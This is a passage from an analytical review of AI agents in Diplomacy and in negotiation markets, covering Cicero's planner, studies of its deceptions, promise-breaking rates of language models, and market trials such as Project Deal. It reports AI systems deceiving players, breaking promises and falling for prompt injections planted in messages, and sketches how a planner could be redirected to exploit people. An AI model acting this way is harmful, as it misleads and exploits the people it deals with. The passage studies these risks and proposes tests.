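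Cicero therefore refines these predictions with a planning algorithm called piKL, which assumes that each player wants a good result but also tends to play as people usually do. It predicts that player *i* will choose the policy πᵢ, a set of probabilities over possible orders, that maximises

*U*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = *u*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − κ × D_KL(πᵢ ∥ τᵢ).

Here π₋ᵢ is the other players' policies, *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s expected value, and τᵢ is the imitation model's prediction. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy departs from that prediction, and the constant κ sets the size of the penalty for departing. Bakhtin and colleagues call this constant λ, but it is unrelated to the objective weight.

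If the other players' policies stay fixed, the probability of an order *a* is proportional to τᵢ(*a*) × exp(*Q*ᵢ(*a*)/κ), where *Q*ᵢ(*a*) is its expected value for player *i*. Suppose England has promised not to attack, the imitation model gives an 80% chance that it will keep its word, and attacking would raise England's expected value by 0.1. piKL then predicts an attack with a probability of 22% if κ is 1, 40% if κ is 0.1, and 97% if κ is 0.02. Cicero has no separate way of detecting lies in other players' messages, so it relies on this balance between what people usually do after such a conversation and what they would gain by doing something else.

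Balancing search with imitation can improve both play and prediction. In games without messages, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) found that piKL with κ at 0.1 predicted people's moves as accurately as the imitation model and scored much higher. With κ at 0.001, it still predicted people's moves about 6% better than search without the imitation term.

Cicero predicts each player's orders separately, based on its conversation with that player. If it plans an attack with Germany, for example, it has to take into account that England doesn't know about the plan when predicting England's orders. Cicero then looks for its own best orders given these predictions, using a smaller κ so that it can depart further from ordinary human play. It learned to estimate the value of positions by playing against itself, with a penalty for straying too far from human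 behaviour.

The planner controls the dialogue through intents, which are planned orders for Cicero and the player it is talking to. Cicero's own intent is the set of orders it currently plans to give that turn. For the other player, the planner considers orders they are likely to give or would benefit from, and picks the ones best for Cicero. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters turns these intents into a message. For example, if Cicero plans to take Bulgaria with Italy's help, it might ask Italy for support there. Cicero recalculates the intents whenever it sends or receives a message.

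Several filters then check the message. One set of classifiers caught 83% of nonsensical messages in a small test, and another filter removes messages that don't fit the intents. A third predicts how everyone would respond to the message and rejects it if it would make Cicero's planned orders less valuable. This filter is meant to prevent mistakes such as telling England which territory Cicero is about to attack.

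Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league between August and October 2022. Meta hadn't told them that they were facing an AI in those games. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. The games allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, which may have made Cicero's mistakes harder to notice.

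### What would stay the same under another objective

Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which Cicero, playing France, offers England a truce. If England agrees to leave the English Channel, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will leave, withdraws its own fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England refuses angrily, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack, attacks Edinburgh and keeps its armies where they are. The same model and planning algorithm produce both responses. A France that wanted to betray England could also use the 85% prediction, because it suggests when the Channel will be undefended.

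Someone could redirect Cicero by adding England's value, weighted by λ, to Cicero's own value in the final choice of orders. Both values are available because Cicero's value model already estimates results for every player. The table shows how each part of Cicero serves an alliance or an attack, and how the change would affect that part.

| Part of Cicero | Use with an ally | Use against a target | Effect of changing λ |
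|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of other players | Will the ally give the promised support? | Which territory will the target leave open? | Little at first |
| Value estimates | Compare joint plans | Compare attacks | Still usable, but they assume that everyone later plays for their own score |
| Choice of orders | Pick the best orders for Cicero | Pick the best orders for Cicero | Follows the new objective |
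| Dialogue model | Propose a plan | Discuss something else, or mislead | None, but the new intents may be unfamiliar |

The dialogue model has already shown this last weakness. Bakhtin and colleagues found that hostile intents sometimes fell outside its training data, because people rarely tell a player that they plan to attack them. A more hostile version of Cicero would probably have this problem more often.

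However, Meta trained Cicero to maximise its own score from the start rather than converting it from a cooperative system, so its objective weight was 0 both when it helped an ally and when it attacked one. Cicero's predictions supported both kinds of behaviour under a single reward, whereas Dezfouli and colleagues used their frozen network with two different rewards. Cicero is therefore good evidence that alliance and attack can share the same components, but it doesn't show how much work conversion would take.

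Cicero's training data also made it easier to use the same models of other players for both alliances and attacks. Diplomacy players often betray each other, so the records include broken promises and surprise attacks, which a mediator's records might lack. Because the seven players' scores add up to a fixed total, a planner that weighted them all equally would rate every outcome the same. A cooperative Cicero would therefore have to favour particular allies, which makes it a poor stand-in for a mediator that tries to benefit everyone.

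One system can show that such sharing is possible, but not how common it is or whether a language model without separate parts would work the same way. A more direct test of redirection would be to change λ for one ally partway through a set of games while keeping the predictions frozen.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) dispute both this description and one designer's statement that Cicero would never intentionally backstab its allies. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, and they looked for examples in the game transcripts.

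In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea, and afterwards told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because Cicero made its plan with Germany before it reassured England. In another game, Cicero played Austria and broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia, explaining that it had expected Russia to betray it first. After a ten-minute outage, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

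Cicero's design allows such behaviour. Its messages reflect its planned orders for the current turn, but its intents for later turns come from a model that imitates people, so a promise about next year may have no connection to any plan. Even an honest promise about the current turn can become false if a later message changes the plan, and the filter for harmful disclosures discourages Cicero from warning the person affected. "Premeditated" is therefore a little too strong for the North Sea case, because the planner may never have represented the reassurance as part of a trick, though England would have been misled either way.

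*AI Deception* and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) both mention Meta's efforts to train Cicero on truthful data. Those efforts seem to have been narrower than the two papers suggest, since Bakhtin and colleagues used the truthful subset to train the model that labelled messages with intents, while the dialogue model learned to reproduce human messages more generally. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* still classifies Cicero as deceptive, because it defines deception by what a system leads people to accept, not by what its designers intended.

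In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how often Cicero deceived people, which a few transcripts can't establish. They used 24 new games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. The players knew they were facing an AI. They marked messages they believed were lies, and a program compared promised moves with actual orders.

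| Sender and recipient | Messages the recipient thought were lies | Messages with a detected broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 14.4% | 0.76% |
| Person to a person | 7.1% | 1.5% |

People suspected Cicero of lying about twice as often as they suspected each other, but the program detected broken commitments by Cicero about half as often as by people. Neither measure is very reliable. People correctly identified only five lies in 2,276 messages from other people, and about half of the broken commitments that the program flagged were false alarms. The program also missed broken alliances and plans that developed over long conversations, so it might not have caught the North Sea deception. Cicero may well have broken fewer specific promises than people did and still misled some of them badly.

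### Strategy more than persuasion

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games in Wongkamjan and colleagues' study. It filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally skilled. It also averaged more supply centres than people did with each of the seven powers.

Cicero's conversation seems to have contributed much less. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, three copies could send messages and the other four could not. The talking copies gained only 0.2 more supply centres with messages about game moves than with random messages from old games (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. In the games with people, 10.9% of Cicero's attempts to change a person's orders succeeded, compared with 21.1% of people's attempts with each other.

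The team didn't silence Cicero in games with people, and players who know they are talking to an AI may be harder to persuade. Communication does seem to matter among people. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* that all eight tactics they studied, from discussing moves to apologising, correlated weakly and positively with gains in supply centres. But a player in a strong position may simply have more to negotiate about. Someone redirecting Cicero would probably get the most value from its planner and predictions, since there is little evidence that it was an exceptional manipulator.

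### Language models that play without special training

General language models can now play Diplomacy without training on the game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that describes the board in text and lists the legal moves. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score.

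The team also used GPT-4o to identify promises in eight games for each of four models and to check whether the next orders fulfilled them. The table shows the share of promises that each model broke.

| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
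| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models keep promises that require little of them and break those that would limit their options. Incompetence could also explain much of this pattern. To keep a promise of support, a model must write a correct order, which models often failed to do, and the team counted a failure to act as a broken promise. Broken promises in the first two columns are better evidence of betrayal, because a model could have kept them by doing nothing. Kimi-K2 was much less reliable than Gemini on these promises.

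Every's *AI Diplomacy* (2025), an account of a related contest between 18 models, describes o3 as scheming and manipulative and says Anthropic's Claude models often chose peace over victory. The project's Product Hunt launch page claims that Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone, even when it was losing. These are the organisers' impressions, without betrayal rates to support them, but they suggest that a model can keep its usual restraint in a game that rewards betrayal.

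Prompts also made a large difference. Duffy and colleagues wrote increasingly aggressive instructions that discouraged models from leaving units in place. With the most aggressive version, Devstral-Small won 9 of 10 games as France, up from 3 of 10. That prompt also included more examples of how to write support orders, so some of the gain probably came from better instruction rather than aggression. Every reports that aggressive prompting turned GPT-5 from a "patsy" into a serious contender, while Claude Sonnet 4 played well without it.

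In another test, Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey which method of persuasion to use. Lies and apologies improved relations more often than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A command from a fake administrator worked better still, succeeding 31% of the time compared with 11% for lies. Mistral-Small played all the targets, so the results may be due more to that model's gullibility than to how persuasion works in general.

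Training on the game can improve agents beyond what prompts achieve. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-235B-A22B mainly to gain supply centres, at a cost of about $30,000. They analysed one run in which the model improved and one in which it didn't. They also used findings from the training records to improve an untrained agent's prompt, which raised its score by 14.2%.

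One hypothesis from the team's automated summaries was that, during training, the model changed how often it proposed pacts to powers it secretly planned to attack. When the team gave this hypothesis to other language models, it didn't significantly help them tell samples of play from early in training apart from later ones (p = 0.65). Each sample was only 250 tokens long, which may be too short to contain both a promise and its betrayal. Like Cicero, the model was trained to pursue its own gain. It started as a general assistant, so the $30,000 is not what it would cost to convert a cooperative Diplomacy player into a hostile one.

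## Market trials and the effect of giving everyone a negotiating agent

Diplomacy players can all plan, bargain and betray, but someone who faces a redirected mediator or a company's sales agent usually has nothing comparable on their own side. An AI agent that negotiated for them could recognise a bad offer and make a counteroffer, which might remove the other side's advantage. That advantage might instead grow if some people's agents were much better than others'.

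### Why the advantages might cancel out

Economists have mostly been interested in how agents could make bargaining cheaper. Ronald Coase argued that the costs of using markets, such as finding prices and negotiating contracts, explain much of how an economy is organised. He also argued that people could settle many conflicts by private agreement if bargaining cost nothing. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to reduce these costs dramatically.

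Suppose a café's late-night music is worth $50 a month to the owner and does $80 of harm to a neighbour. The neighbour could pay the owner $65 to stop, leaving each of them $15 better off. But if negotiating takes $20 worth of each person's time, they won't bother. Agents that could settle the matter for $1 each would make the deal worthwhile, and neither side would have to outwit the other.

Agents could also help people who rarely negotiate. Most people buy a home only a few times in their lives, often from someone who sells homes every day. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent drawing on millions of past transactions could give anyone the bargaining power of a frequent trader. *Agentic Inequality*, by Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), describes how consumers' agents could compare prices and flag deceptive ones. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) similarly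 argues that agents could reduce the power online platforms have over their users. With such agents available, anyone who redirected a planner against the public would have fewer easy targets.

### Why they might grow

Sharp and colleagues distinguish three kinds of inequality: whether people can get an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. A large company can run thousands of agents in parallel. It can also use customer data to improve its agents, which may attract more customers and produce more data.

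A company that haggles a million times a year can train its counterpart model on people's responses to almost any offer, including unusual ones. A customer's agent may know a lot about negotiation in general but have very few records of that company's behaviour. Even if both sides used the same language model, the company would have data on a much wider range of situations.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes a trial with real goods. For a week in December 2025, 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office had versions of its model Claude buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

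Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants rated the results of all four markets before they learned that the models differed. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then met to exchange the goods.

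Having the better model helped both sellers and buyers. Anthropic compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers (p = 0.030), and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers (p = 0.015). These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. In the mixed markets, Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

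Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that Anthropic found when it compared sales of the same items. Much of the gap may therefore reflect differences in what the two groups bought.

The estimates for identical items also suggest that the effects of equally capable agents nearly cancel out. If a seller and a buyer both switched from Haiku to Opus, the seller's agent would raise the price by $2.68 and the buyer's would lower it by $2.45. Assuming these effects add, the price would rise by 23 cents, and both people would have paid for a better agent to get almost the same deal.

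Part of Opus's advantage may have come from asking higher prices. One Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. The Haiku agent asked for $40 and settled for $35. Opening prices had a similar influence in Cosentino and colleagues' car sales. Asking a higher price doesn't require a good model of the buyer. Claude did predict one participant's taste very well, but it bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

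People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), the average fairness rating was 4.06 for Haiku's deals and 4.05 for Opus's, though deals that seemed unfair in opposite directions could also average out to about 4. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. In a sample this small, the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 people had preferred Opus, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. Still, a loss of a few dollars is easy to overlook, and someone exploiting thousands of people could rely on them not noticing.

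Instructions seemed to matter much less than the choice of model. Some participants asked for a friendly agent, while others told theirs to negotiate hard. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had asked for about $26 more. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Aggressive sellers weren't significantly more likely to sell their items either, and aggressive buyers paid no less. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between models, because Anthropic assigned the models at random but people chose their own instructions.

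The market was also unusually friendly. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and one wanted people to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Nobody had redirected the agents, so the trial mainly shows how unequal ability affects prices when everyone behaves fairly well. The price gap could be much larger if a company designed its agent to exploit customers.

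### Unequal models in simulated markets

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over electronics, vehicles and real estate. The seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. Compared with deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, weaker models negotiating against DeepSeek-R1 paid 1–2% more as buyers and took in 7–14% less as sellers.

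The sellers would lose a larger share of their profit than of the price. For example, if an item costs the seller 80% of the usual price, selling it for 14% less cuts the profit by 70%. The percentages come from only 39 cases, though, and the average payment was about $1.4 million, so they depend mostly on the real estate.

Some weak agents gave away information that a hostile seller could use. Many buyers' agents revealed their budget when the seller asked. Sellers then moved their offers towards that figure, sometimes above the list price, and the buyers accepted. A redirected seller might learn more from one such answer than from a detailed model of how people usually haggle. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the weakest models, also exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases.

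These models are old, but the gap remains with newer ones. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulates bargaining in supply chains, GPT-5.2 earned $931 selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 when they swapped roles. The leading models of different companies also got different results. Gemini 3 Pro earned $587 selling to Qwen3-Max, which earned $315 selling to Gemini. The paper describes some companies' models as more favourable to buyers than others, so two equally advanced agents might get their users quite different deals.

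### When everyone has the same model

Giving everyone the same model would remove this source of inequality but leave others. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini and faced every other agent, which produced about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a rental and a job offer.

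Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals, while those with more dominant instructions got more from the deals they reached. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, which means putting commands into a message to make another model obey them. It got its counterparts to reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed them whenever they offered less than they had revealed they could. Its author worked for a company that specialises in AI negotiation.

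This tactic put the agent in the bottom 4% of the competition in other agents' ratings of the experience. The overall winner prepared carefully before each negotiation and had safeguards to stop other agents from extracting its plans. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and still ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed.

Skilled instructions can therefore be valuable even when every agent uses the same model, which seems to conflict with Project Deal's results. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes another experiment, by Imas and colleagues, in which agents with prompts from different people produced more varied outcomes than people bargaining directly. The results may differ because Vaccaro and colleagues' competitors put more effort into their instructions. They had five days to test and refine their final prompts, whereas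 Anthropic's participants described a style in a short interview. GPT-4o mini is also much weaker than Opus 4.5 and probably easier to trick.

Agents can also share flaws that leave all their users vulnerable at once. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors and businesses' agents made them offers. When the customers' agents started with the three most suitable businesses, the best models achieved close to optimal results. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results often made their choices even worse.

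Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested for order bias, including models from different companies, strongly preferred the first offer it received. The agents chose that offer in 60–100% of cases and rarely chose the third. A business could therefore gain more by replying quickly than by lowering its prices. Giving every customer the best of these agents wouldn't have helped, because they all had the same bias.

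The results on deliberate manipulation were more encouraging. The team had some businesses advertise themselves with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals or commands aimed at the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but when customers used GPT-4o or either of two small open models, the commands often diverted all payments to the manipulative business. Better agents can resist some kinds of manipulation, but people who rely on cheaper ones may remain exposed.

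If many people used the same few models, attacks would also be easier to repeat. A fraudster dealing directly with people has to find out what works on each of them, whereas a trick that fools one copy of a model will probably fool most of the others. But the developer can correct the flaw for everyone at once, so the damage depends largely on how soon the developer discovers it.

### People who face an AI alone

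Someone without an agent has to rely on their own judgement, and AI systems are now very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. In three experiments, an AI or a human tried to change someone's opinion about a UK policy in a text conversation. The table shows the average change on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

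| Persuader | Change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but this didn't significantly improve their results. The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

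Conversations with more factual claims changed opinions more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People were also very bad at telling when their partner had made things up.

In a fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. The effects on opinion mostly faded, though that wouldn't help someone who had already signed a contract. Five to ten months after the first three experiments, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

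The people in these experiments had little at stake and no assistant. An agent that checked claims and condensed long messages might offset some of a sales agent's advantage. Costello and colleagues' models were in some ways better at debunking conspiracy theories than at promoting them. A marketplace could also limit how much and how quickly a sales agent can write, which might help people without an agent.

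Even if everyone had equal access to agents, the companies that supply them would still have a great deal of power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies can decide which positions their models argue for. In a market, one company might supply both the buyer's agent and the seller's. If it redirected both agents slightly towards its own profit, neither would be a reliable check on the other.

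### Equal access and people without agents

An invented example shows how agents could help their users and still hurt everyone else. A seller values an item at $60 and a buyer values it at $100. If neither has an agent, or both have equally good ones, they settle on $80. If only one has an agent, the price moves by $12 in that person's favour. Haggling without an agent takes $5 worth of a person's time, and using an agent costs $1. The table shows what each person gains after these costs.

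| | Seller has an agent | Seller has no agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer has an agent** | Buyer $19, seller $19 | Buyer $31, seller $3 |
| **Buyer has no agent** | Buyer $3, seller $31 | Buyer $15, seller $15 |

If everyone gets an agent, each person's gain rises from $15 to $19 and nobody has an advantage. If only 80% of buyers and sellers get one, and people trade with random partners, those with agents gain $21.40 on average and those without gain $5.40, down from $15 before agents existed. The average across everyone still rises from $15 to $18.20, so a study that reported only this average would miss the harm to people without agents.

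The benefit of equal access also depends on what agents cost. If people kept paying for better agents until each user spent $10 per deal, two users would gain only $10 each, less than if neither had an agent. But a user who gave theirs up alone would gain only $3. Shahidi and colleagues warn that using an agent could be rational for each person yet lead to a poor result overall. Capable agents may also waste some of the gains from trade, as the grocery traders did when they trained against each other and reached fewer deals.

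People with agents might give some protection to people without them. If enough people had agents that refused bad offers, and a self-interested planner couldn't tell who had one, its best choice would be to treat everyone fairly, as in the ten-unit game. In practice it could probably tell, because an agent replies much faster than a person.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions two proposed remedies for unequal agents: baseline services, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. A free basic agent would help most of the people in the bottom row of the table who have to face a seller's agent. Credentials would protect people with weak agents from strong ones, but might prevent those people from dealing with large companies.

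### Evidence that would decide between the two cases

Everyone in Project Deal had an agent, so the trial can't show what happens to people without one. A better test would randomly assign many separate markets to have no agents, agents for some people, or equal agents for everyone. Researchers would measure how much each person gained after subtracting the cost of any agent. If the advantages cancel out, people without agents should do about as well in the mixed markets as in markets with no agents. If the advantages grow, they should do worse in the mixed markets, and worse still as more of the others get agents.

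The trials should also include a few sellers' agents that have been redirected to exploit buyers. Researchers could then compare the losses of buyers who have no agent, a basic agent, or an agent running the same model as the attacker. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether basic agents eventually become good enough to stop most manipulation or attackers stay ahead.

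A test for shared flaws would need some markets where everyone uses copies of one model and others where the models come from several companies. The attackers should have time to look for weaknesses before trading begins. If they take much more in the single-model markets, giving everyone the same agent would remove the differences between users but create a new risk.

The trials should last for months and involve sums that people care about, because competition can reduce inequality between agents only if users discover that theirs is doing badly. Half of the participants could regularly see how their prices compare with everyone else's. If they switched to better agents and the others didn't, publishing such comparisons might do more to reduce the inequality than giving everyone an agent they can't judge.
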